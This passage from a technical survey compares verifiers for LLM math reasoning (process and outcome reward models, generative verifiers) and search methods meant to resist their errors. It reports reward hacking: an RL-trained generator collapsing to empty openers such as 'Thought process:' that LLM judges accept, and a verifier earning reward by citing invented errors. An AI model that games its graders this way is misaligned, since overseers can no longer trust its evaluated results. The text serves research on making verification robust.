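The PRM trained on human labels raised accuracy from 65.8% to 76.0% in best-of-N. When it guided the search, accuracy was only about 61%, lower than for a single answer. Sampling settings may differ between the two experiments, but the gap is large, so choosing a scorer for search by its best-of-N results is clearly risky.

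One likely reason is that correctness labels don't separate useful steps from harmless ones, while outcome labels give lower scores to steps that lead nowhere. A comparison within the state propagation method, described below, supports this. Its beam search averaged 59.7% over the two problem sets with step labels alone and 69.5% with outcome labels alone. In best-of-N, the same two versions were only about two points apart. But the data may explain part of the difference, because Gan and colleagues used only a fifth of PRM800K for step labels and took the outcome labels from a different collection of solutions, with three times as many examples in each training batch.

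ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find wrong steps, but an OVM estimates how likely a partial solution is to reach the correct answer. This difference helps explain why the OVM scores only 37.6 on ProcessBench despite its stronger search results. A correct step on a hard problem can have a value of 0.3, and a wrong step that the generator usually repairs can have a value of 0.7, so any fixed cutoff will misjudge at least one of them. An OVM is therefore a poor tool for locating errors, even where it is a decent guide for search.

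*Pseudo-labels* are labels that a model assigns to its own training data. In this experiment, the PRM learned from the human labels and also labelled the steps of solutions that had only a final mark. It labelled a step correct if it scored the step at 0.9 or more and wrong if it scored it at 0.1 or less, and it ignored the rest. Searches guided by this PRM did worse than those guided by the OVM, and their results varied more. On Gaokao, as the pool grew, accuracy was 56.4%, 49.9% and 53.4% with the PRM and 61.7%, 64.8% and 63.0% with the OVM.

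This PRM may have collapsed in training. Its best-of-N accuracy equals that of a single answer, and an F1 of 2.1 is what you would expect if it classified almost every step the same way. Pseudo-labelling started at the beginning of training, when the PRM's confident predictions were probably poor, and training on them would have reinforced its mistakes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of producing pseudo-labels than against the idea itself.

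The most successful scorer in the comparison, reasoning state propagation, learns from both kinds of label. It estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks sound reasoning, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs unsound reasoning. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the generator averages the van's two speeds, with $\alpha = 0.8$, the score falls from 1 to 0.2. If it then identifies the mistake and starts again, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the score rises to 0.91. In training, human labels set the target for $p_t$ at the steps they cover, and the final mark sets the target for the last $p_t$. Because each score depends on the one before, the final mark also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps.

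This scorer's accuracy rose with every increase in the number of candidates on both problem sets, which is encouraging, though 48 candidates is a modest number. A simpler scorer, which used the step labels and applied the final mark only to the last step, reached 75% to 76% on MATH-500, so having both kinds of label accounts for much of the gain.

Each score also depends less on the previous one than the formula suggests. In the trained model, lowering one score by 0.5 typically lowers the next by only about 0.05. A step that only sounds like a correction might therefore restore a high score after a real mistake, which would give a search a new flaw to exploit.

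Gan and colleagues also used the same scorers as rewards in reinforcement learning, but only when all the generator's attempts at a problem had failed. Average accuracy over six problem sets was 63.0% with no scorer, 62.9% with the OVM, 59.0% with the PRM trained on human labels and 65.4% with state propagation.

### Cheap scores, and many of them

A classifier PRM reads a solution and outputs a score after each step without generating text. If it can reuse its earlier computations, scoring a new step takes little more compute than reading that step. An OVM needs the same amount of compute, since the two differ only in their training labels. Both are therefore practical for a beam search that needs hundreds of scores per problem.

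But every score is another chance for a large error, and a ten-round search with 16 candidates per round needs 160 scores, compared with 16 for best-of-16. OVMs share this problem, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments, searches guided by either kind of scorer ended with lower coverage than plain sampling.

Classifier PRMs differ widely in how well they find errors, mostly because their training labels differ. The 7-billion-parameter classifiers described earlier scored between 28.9 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. Even the better ones gave high scores to harmless openings and to steps that were fluent but wrong.

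### Verifiers that write out a check

A *generative verifier* writes an assessment of the solution before it gives a verdict. To turn the verdict into a number, a program ends the assessment with a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and reads off the probability that the model's next word is "Yes". The model can write several assessments of the same solution, and the program averages the results. With $K$ written checks $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of a solution $s$ to problem $q$, the score is

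$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid q, s, v_i)$$

Suppose a verifier runs four checks on the step that averages the van's speeds. Three account for the van spending longer on the slow leg and give "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. The fourth misses the error and gives 0.98. The average is 0.26, so one mistaken check does limited damage. Averaging doesn't help if all four miss the error, the limit Buvanesh and colleagues met when models repeatedly judged their own solutions.

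Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) established much of this approach in *Generative Verifiers*. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro check solutions to grade-school math problems, giving it a correct solution for reference. They kept the checks that reached the right verdict and fine-tuned small Gemma models on them. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution being checked uses $10 as the combined price, so it gets $8 for the bundle instead of $16. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier gave it 0.0015, averaged over 32 checks.

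In best-of-N selection, the largest of these verifiers raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier was trained only on grade-school problems. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without first writing out its reasoning did about as well as a classifier or slightly better, so most of the advantage came from the written reasoning.

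These verifiers judged finished solutions. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, extended the method to unfinished ones. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check partial and complete solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept 1,000 checks, covering about 8,000 steps, in which every verdict matched the human label. They then fine-tuned that model and three smaller reasoning models on these checks to produce four versions of ThinkPRM. Training the largest took four and a half hours on one GPU.

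Much of the benefit of fine-tuning came from getting the models to produce usable verdicts. Before fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict on more than half the solutions, often because it repeated itself or ran out of space. Fine-tuning reduced that share to about 2%. Selecting training checks by their step verdicts was also important. When Khalifa and colleagues selected them only by whether the last verdict matched the final answer, they got nearly twice as many checks, but the model trained on them was a clearly worse guide for beam search.

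That search was run on 100 MATH-500 problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator. The 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat a classifier built from the same base model by about 5 points, although the classifier had trained on all 712,000 step labels in the paper's copy of PRM800K. Averaging four checks per candidate added more than 5 points. With only 100 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

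Longer checking helped up to a point. Prompts such as "Let's verify again" made ThinkPRM recheck its verdict. With this extra checking, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 15 F1 points higher than a classifier of the same size on 200 hard solutions from ProcessBench. The untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. In best-of-N, averaging eight checks was little better than averaging four.

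Khalifa and colleagues also describe two weaknesses that affect search. The probability of "Yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it barely distinguishes between plausible candidates. And once ThinkPRM has judged one step wrong, it becomes more likely to reject later steps, so one mistaken judgment can lead it to reject a correct solution.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) add code execution to the check. For each step, their verifier writes an analysis and a short Python program, then sees the program's output before giving its verdict. They trained it on 23,000 examples built from MATH's training problems. They labelled a step good if the chance of success, estimated from rollouts, was at least 80% of what it had been before the step, and kept a solution only if a language-model judge agreed with all its labels.

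This rule corrects one fault of hard labels by marking a harmful step as bad even when some rollouts recover from it. In the van problem, averaging the speeds lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, a ratio of 0.4, so the step counts as bad. But the step "The van uses the same road both ways" leaves the chance at 0.5 and passes with a ratio of 1. A search guided by GenPRM could therefore still waste rounds on true but useless steps.

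On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 with one check and 80.5 with eight. A verifier trained on the same data to answer without any check scored 60.0, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 78.3. The program contributed little to GenPRM's score, since the written analysis alone scored 79.3 with eight checks.

QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that generated GenPRM's training checks, scored 83.7, slightly more than the 82.6 scored by the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM with eight checks. Much of the skill at verification therefore seems to come from general reasoning ability, and stronger reasoning models may make better verifiers with little special training.

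*GenPRM* tests how well verifiers select among finished solutions, with up to 256 samples per problem on two sets of competition problems. GenPRM beat the classifiers in these tests, and its lead grew with more samples and more checks. This is useful evidence that GenPRM resists best-of-N pressure, but a step-by-step search would be a much harder test.

### When the same compute would buy more votes

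The comparisons above mostly count solutions and leave out the text that the verifier writes. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count both. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, and the same model writes both, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. They allowed checks to be twice as long as solutions, so $\lambda = 2$. At 32 checks per solution, each candidate costs as much as 65 solutions without checks, and four candidates cost as much as a majority vote over 260.

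With an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 128 MATH problems, the generative verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Improving on majority voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. Majority voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the verifier is worth using mainly once more votes no longer help. It helped most on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. *GenPRM* reports the same pattern for its own verifier, with voting better at small token budgets and checking better at large ones.

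Singhi and colleagues also asked how to divide a large budget between solutions and checks. The best number of each grew with the budget, and the growth exponent for solutions was 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks. Extra budget should therefore go first to more solutions, while the number of checks grows more slowly.

Checking every step of a search takes even more compute. ThinkPRM's training checks averaged about 1,000 tokens for nine or ten steps, or about 110 tokens per step. A ten-round beam search with 16 candidates writes 160 steps, which is about 8,000 tokens if each step has 50. If the verifier rechecks every partial solution from the beginning, it checks 880 steps and writes about 96,000 tokens. With that many tokens, a generator of the same size could write about 190 more complete solutions. GenPRM is designed to keep the checks of earlier steps and write one only for the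 new step, which would avoid most of this repetition.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Written reasoning can find errors that a single reading misses, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that it also makes a verifier harder to fool. During a reinforcement learning run, the generator's answers shrank to openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accepted them as correct.

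They then tested ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the response, and had only to decide whether the response matched the answer. The table shows how often judges accepted a response with no content:

| Judge | "Thought process:" on GSM8K | Average over all tests | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
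| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.9% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

OpenAI's o1 reasons before it answers, but it still accepted "Thought process:" on a third of the GSM8K questions. Asking the Qwen judges to reason in writing, and taking a vote over five attempts by each, lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised its GSM8K error from 87.6% to 95.5%. The 7-billion-parameter judge's average error rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, and its GSM8K error rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

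Removing the question from the prompt cut the larger judge's error on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves the problem itself, finds that its answer matches the reference, and accepts the response without properly examining it. Asking for written reasoning would encourage this. Khalifa and colleagues saw a related fault in untrained judges, which sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution.

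The retrained judge was trained on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 new ones, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution, labeled "No". None of the ten test responses appeared among them, so the resistance carried over to new strings. The judge's agreement with people stayed high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

These failures involve judges that compare a response with a known answer. A verifier in a search normally has no such answer and may fail differently. The remedy also needs changing for a search over steps, because a sentence like "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B" is worthless as a complete answer but can be a reasonable first step. A step scorer that learned to reject every such sentence would discard sound partial solutions.

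### Checking the verifier's own criticisms

A verifier's written critique can reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a model to judge mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, they rewarded the verifier only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while describing an error that didn't exist.

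They added a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the listed problems are real and whether they justify the score. Experts had rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The verifier's reward became a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

A critique with the right score now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rejects its reasons. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier supplied both quality ratings, and training had optimized for high ratings from it, so part of the rise may come from critiques that rate higher without being better.

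Shao and colleagues also used the two models to label new proofs. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the problems they reported were valid. A proof received the lowest score any critique gave it if the vote upheld enough critiques with that score, and a 1 if no critique found a valid problem. In the last two rounds of training, this replaced human labelling. As the generator improved, its new proofs were used to train the verifier that would judge later ones.

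The final system was a single model that both wrote and checked proofs. For each hard problem, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then paired each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs with eight critiques, preferring critiques that reported problems, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. A full run can produce more than 8,000 proofs, and over half a million critiques if every proof gets 64.

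Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. Experts also graded its proofs for the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench. The system beat DeepMind's gold-medal DeepThink system on the basic half and was competitive with it on the advanced half.

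This is the strongest evidence in this comparison that a generative verifier can withstand heavy selection. The search had thousands of chances to find a proof that looked right but was wrong, and people checked the proofs it selected. But the evidence covers fewer than 100 problems, even including IMO-ProofBench, and there is no curve of expert-graded accuracy against search size that could show whether accuracy starts to decline. The same model wrote and judged the proofs, so it could miss the same errors in both roles. The search also revised whole proofs, so the verifier never compared unfinished ones.

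### Which verifier to use

| Verifier | Scores unfinished work? | Cost of a score | Finding errors | What fools it | Tests under growing pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Normally not | One reading | Doesn't locate them | Convincing wrong solutions | Best-of-N, with declines at large N |
| OVM | Yes | One reading | Poor at locating them | Wrong steps that often precede right answers | Beam search, with coverage losses |
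| Classifier PRM | Yes | One reading | Fair to good, depending on labels | Harmless openings, filler, fluent wrong steps | Beam search, with gains and declines |
| Generative verifier | Yes, if trained on step checks | Hundreds or thousands of written tokens | Best | Empty answers in some set-ups, errors that every check misses | Small beam searches, best-of-256, revision of whole proofs |

For a search over steps, a classifier PRM trained on carefully filtered labels is the sensible default, because the search needs hundreds of scores and writing a check at every step takes a lot of compute. If outcome labels are also available, the results of Gan and colleagues are a good reason to train on both. An OVM is a reasonable choice when nobody has labelled any steps.

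A generative verifier is usually better used to check a short list of finished solutions, especially on hard problems where more votes no longer help. Several experiments suggest that it finds errors that classifiers miss. It is much less certain that it can guide step-by-step search without being exploited. ThinkPRM's searches used at most 16 beams on 100 problems, while Snell and colleagues' PRM lost accuracy on easy problems as the budget grew to 256. Until someone tests a generative verifier at comparable budgets and counts how many of the selected solutions are wrong, its higher ProcessBench score is no reason to trust it with a wider search.

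## Making the search harder to exploit

A more accurate verifier gives a search fewer errors to exploit, but a wide enough search can still find the ones that remain. Developers can also change how the search uses the verifier's scores, train the verifier on mistakes it scores too highly, or limit how hard the search optimizes.

### Keeping candidates that differ

Rewordings of one overrated step can fill a beam. Searching separate subtrees helps only partly, because the search in each subtree still follows the highest score. In August 2026, Joo and Klabjan, who proved that noisy scores can eliminate every viable candidate, proposed a different selection rule called *maximin search*, which chooses each round's survivors as a set, favoring sets whose members score well and differ from one another.

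Let $s_i$ be the score of candidate $i$, and $K_{ij}$ the similarity of candidates $i$ and $j$, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Set $q_i = 1$ for the candidates to keep and $q_i = 0$ for the rest. The search keeps the $m$ candidates that maximize

$$\sum_i q_i s_i \;-\; E\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}}$$

The first sum alone would give ordinary beam search. The second term is the largest total error the kept candidates could have, assuming that similar texts have similar scoring errors and that $E$ limits how large those errors can be. For two identical texts it is $2E$, because both have the same error, and for two unrelated texts it is only $1.41E$. The whole expression is therefore the lowest true total the set could have, and the search picks the set for which this minimum is highest.

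Suppose a search on the van problem has four first steps and keeps two. Two of them average the speeds in slightly different words and score 0.80 and 0.78. A third works out the time for the outward leg and scores 0.74, and the fourth remarks that the van uses the same road both ways and scores 0.60. The two averaging steps have a similarity of 0.95, every other pair has 0.61, and E is 0.5:

| Pair kept | Total score | Penalty | Result |
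|---|---|---|---|
| Both averaging steps | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Better averaging step and outward time | 1.54 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Better averaging step and same road | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Outward time and same road | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Ordinary beam search keeps both averaging steps and drops the sound one, while maximin search keeps the sound step and one averaging step. But if the sound step had scored 0.68, maximin search would have dropped it too, so the method helps only candidates that would otherwise narrowly miss selection.

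With 64 candidates and 16 places, there are about 490 trillion possible sets, so the program looks for a good set rather than the best one. It builds a set greedily, with some randomness, and then swaps members as long as the result improves. At N = 16, this adds less than 0.3% to the running time.

One weakness of the method is that nobody knows the true $E$, so Joo and Klabjan estimate it from how much the PRM's scores vary within each solution. A persuasive wrong solution whose steps all score about 0.9 has almost no variation, so it adds little to the penalty. After the first step, each solution has only one score, so the estimate would be zero and the first cut would work like ordinary beam search.

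The second is the measure of similarity. The program compares the PRM's internal representations of the partial solutions and scales the result so that the median pair of candidates always has a similarity of 0.61. If all 16 candidates reword one faulty step, the scaling makes their small differences look like ordinary variety. Maximin search can keep a different idea only if the generator has proposed one.

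Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators and a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with "beam" meaning ordinary PRM-guided beam search:

| Generator and N | MATH-500, best-of-N | MATH-500, beam | MATH-500, maximin | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, beam | GSM8K, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
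| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |

Maximin search beat ordinary beam search in seven of these eight comparisons and best-of-N in all eight. Most of the gaps are too small to mean much on their own, but their direction is consistent.

Joo and Klabjan report an average relative gain of 17–35% over ordinary beam search, but this depends heavily on AIME. Their results table gives average gains of 26–28% at N = 16 and 3–9% at N = 64. Without the two AIME sets, the average is between 1% and 4% at either budget. With Phi-3.5-mini at N = 16, for example, accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, or from 1.3 problems to 2.7, averaged over three runs. Their text also describes a rise from 6.7% to 13.3% for the same generator at N = 64,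 but the table has 7.8% and 8.9%.

Random noise hurt maximin search much less than ordinary search. The percentages from Joo and Klabjan's test imply that adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 made maximin search solve one fewer problem in 100, and ordinary search nine fewer. At a standard deviation of 3, the losses were four and 12. Noise makes the scores within a solution vary more, which probably raises the penalty, so the search relies more on variety and less on the scores. That is a sensible response to random error, but an exploit need not make the scores erratic, so this experiment doesn't show how the method would respond to one.

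On the same 100 problems, leaving out the swaps lowered accuracy from 79% to 77%. Joo and Klabjan take this as a sign that optimizing harder helps when the objective allows for scoring errors. That would be an important result if it held up, but the difference here is only two problems.

### Sampling instead of maximizing

A search is less likely to pick an exploit if it chooses candidates at random, with probability proportional to their scores, instead of keeping the highest-scoring ones. Take the earlier example in which one candidate step in a hundred carries an exploit, and suppose these steps score 0.95 while the others average 0.5. A pool of 256 candidates usually contains an exploit, and a search that keeps the highest scores then keeps it. Random selection picks an exploit about 2% of the time, however large the pool. But it also makes less use of accurate scores, because it picks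 a sound step at 0.8 over a faulty one at 0.4 only two times out of three.

*Particle filtering* applies this idea to a whole group of partial solutions. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues used it with language models in *Rollout Roulette* (2025). In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Extend each of N partial solutions by one step.
2. Give each a weight based on its score.
3. Draw N survivors at random in proportion to the weights, allowing repeats.
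4. Repeat from step 1 until the solutions end.

A low-scored partial solution can survive the draw, and a high-scored one may get several copies. If the program weights the draw by the full score in every round, and exploited solutions keep scoring 0.95 while the others stay around 0.5, the exploited share grows from 1% to about 86% after ten rounds. If it instead uses the ratio of each score to the previous one, the share stays at about 2%, because the exploit counts only once.

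In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Dhruv Rohatgi and colleagues cite Puri and colleagues as evidence that sampling handles imperfect scorers better than maximizing does. They also point out that these methods typically can't backtrack, and that nobody has proved how well they work with limited computation.

### When exact scores mislead beam search

Beam search can fail even with exact scores, and in such cases sampling can do much better. In a 20-digit version of an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a solution is a string of zeros and ones. A string that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

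The exact value of a partial solution is the average reward over its continuations. For a string that starts with 0, this is 1/1,024 throughout the first half, because a random continuation gets the last ten digits right only once in 1,024 tries. For a string that starts with 1, it is twice that, 1/512. A beam that holds 512 strings or fewer drops every string that starts with 0 by the tenth digit, so the search ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to the values picks 0 as the first digit a third of the time. From the eleventh digit on, the right choice at each step can be identified from its value, so every string that starts with 0 earns the full reward. The average reward is therefore about 1/3, which is about 170 times the reward from beam search.

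This happens because beam search looks for the best single solution, while the score describes the average continuation. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better in other cases.

### Going back at random

Sampling has its own difficulty with long solutions, because small errors in the scores add up. Rohatgi and colleagues want a program to produce each correct solution in proportion to how often the generator would write it. With exact values, the program can do this simply by picking each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for the step times the value after it. If the generator proposes two steps equally often and they lead to right answers 20% and 80% of the time, the program picks the second 80% of the time.

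Suppose a solution is a string of the letters a, b and c, and is correct if it contains no c. The scorer is exact except that it overrates strings ending in a by 10%. The program should pick a and b equally often, but it picks a 52.4% of the time. The distance between its output and the target, measured from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), is about 0.19 with 100 letters, 0.55 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 10,000. Every string is still correct, but at 10,000 letters the program almost never produces a typical one.

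In another example, the score arrives one step late, so it reflects every step except the newest. All the candidates for the next step then get the same score, so choosing among them by score is no better than chance.

A late score is still useful to a program that can go back. The algorithm of Rohatgi and colleagues, VGB, moves around the tree of partial solutions at random. From a partial solution $s_{1:t}$ with estimated value $\hat V$, it gives each possible move a weight:

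$$\text{back one step: } \hat V(s_{1:t}) \qquad\quad \text{on to } s_{t+1}\text{: } \pi(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t})\,\hat V(s_{1:t+1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator's probability for the next step. The program then picks a move in proportion to the weights. (Half the time it stays where it is, which the proof requires.)

Suppose the PRM scores the averaging step in the van problem at 0.8, but the scores of its continuations average only 0.2. Going back has a weight of 0.8 and going on has a total weight of 0.2, so the program goes back in 80% of its moves from that step. If the continuations also averaged 0.8, it would go back in half of them. Doubling a partial solution's score doubles the weights of both entering it and backing out, so an error in the score cancels out over a long run.

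Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this works under two conditions. Every intermediate score must lie within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, and the program must be able to check finished solutions exactly. The output then comes as close to the target as anyone wants, even for long solutions with large $\varepsilon$. But the number of moves grows roughly as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ for a solution of $H$ steps, and because the walk often stops at an unfinished solution, the program may have to repeat it about $H$ times.

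Neither condition fits an exploited PRM well. If a step has a 1% chance of leading to a right answer and the PRM scores it 0.86, the score is off by a factor of 86, and the fourth power of 86 is about 55 million. Most new mathematics problems also lack exact checks. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't need exact checks and requires errors to be limited only on average. In that case, the algorithm still produces most good solutions reasonably often, but it may also produce bad ones, so another method is needed to tell them apart. Low squared error in the logarithm of the value isn't enough for even this weaker guarantee, although squared error is the usual target when training a scorer by regression.

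The experiments are small. In one, a model trained from scratch had to complete strings of brackets, starting from an opening unlike its training data. Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with best-of-N and sampling, both over short blocks, at many settings. Neither method was both more accurate and more varied than VGB at any setting. In another experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct mix of lengths better than step-by-step sampling without backtracking, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but did about equally well on the mix of data types. VGB generally used more computation than the methods it outperformed. None of these experiments used a PRM on mathematics problems, so they support the theory but don't show that VGB would improve the searches described earlier.

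### Training against a model that invents mistakes

Changing the search does not stop the PRM from accepting some wrong steps. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) try to fix this by training the PRM against an opponent model. Both models start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The opponent rewrites a correct step from a reference solution in the MATH dataset. It gets a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 for each correct judgment and −1 for each incorrect one.

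The two models take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the solution steps used to train the PRM are correct ones from the reference solutions. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the opponent, so that the PRM can still detect old mistakes as it learns to detect new ones.

The opponent's mistakes became subtler over time. In a problem about rolling a die, it first miscounted the odd faces, and later misread the rules in a way that looked consistent. Towards the end, it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one. This is the same kind of mistake as averaging the van's two speeds, and it is encouraging that training produced it without anyone specifying it.

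Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four generators, with up to 120 billion parameters, on five problem sets. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest rival PRM, but averaging their results for the individual sets gives about 2.3 points. The discrepancy matters most for their claim that PRMs trained on fixed data become less useful as generators get stronger. That claim relies on an average of 72.6% for the rival PRM with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma generator, but that PRM's scores on the five sets average 79.9%.

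The new PRM's gains came on unfamiliar problems. It scored 4 to 6 points higher than its rival on OlympiadBench with every generator, but was level or up to 1.8 points behind on MATH-500, which resembles the training problems. One would hope for this pattern from training on a changing set of mistakes, but it comes from a single experiment.

The PRM also worked as a reward in reinforcement learning, raising a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 76.8% to 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on final answers. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a PRM than choosing among a few candidates, but Juneja and colleagues report only the final accuracy, which doesn't show whether longer training would have led to exploitation.

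The PRM learns to catch only the kinds of mistakes that the opponent makes. It still accepted steps that used a theorem where its conditions don't hold, such as applying the alternating series test to a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their opponent was too small to produce such errors. In a comparison of model sizes, enlarging the opponent helped more than enlarging the PRM.

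The labels could also introduce errors. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. It could label a correct step "wrong" for taking a different route, and the PRM would then learn to reject that step.

The main gap in the evidence is that the searches used at most five samples per step. An opponent that rewrites one step at a time also differs from a search that selects over many rounds. Retraining the PRM on the highest-scored wrong solutions from the search itself, with their first errors marked, would be a closer match. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they had annotators label wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly.

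### A score that cannot recover

Many exploits raise a solution's score after it has already gone wrong, for example by restating the answer confidently. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues design a scorer, the *conditional reward model*, that makes this impossible. For each step it estimates $h_t$, the probability that this step makes a right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The score of a partial solution is the probability that nothing has gone wrong so far:

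$$S_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$$

If the first two steps have $h = 0.05$ and $h = 0.8$, the score falls to 0.95 and then to 0.19. Restating the answer can't raise the score, because each new step multiplies it by $1 - h$, which is never greater than 1. The minimum rule has the same property, but here it is part of what the model learns. Training pushes the final score towards 1 for a right solution and towards 0 for a wrong one, and for wrong solutions it also rewards the model for identifying the first bad step.

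The design has some drawbacks. Even a genuine correction can't restore the score, so the model is a poor fit for generators that correct their own mistakes. The score also drops slightly with every step, which penalizes long solutions. A harmless remark has an $h$ near zero, so a search could still prefer it to a useful step that carries some risk.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer in a beam search with up to 100 candidates, and trained an ordinary PRM on the same rollout-labelled data for comparison. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500:

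| Generator | PRM, N = 4 | PRM, N = 20 | PRM, N = 100 | Conditional, N = 4 | Conditional, N = 20 | Conditional, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.8 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 54.1 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.1 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 56.1 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 42.1 | 41.0 |

The conditional scorer was better in every column, and it was still improving at N = 100 with the two Qwen generators. With Llama, both scorers had stopped improving. A third scorer, trained only on final answers, lost accuracy between 20 and 100 candidates with all three generators, so the test could show a decline.

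A further experiment shows how much of this resistance comes from the labels for the first bad step. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the scorer with different shares of those labels and used them for best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen generator:

| Share of first-error labels used | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
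| 25% | 54.0 | 53.6 | 52.0 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 57.2 | 55.0 |
| All | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

Without the labels, the formula didn't prevent over-optimization, and accuracy fell by almost nine points between 8 and 128 samples. The bottom three rows are nearly equal at N = 8 but spread out by N = 128, so a trial with eight samples would not have shown most of the benefit of the extra labels.

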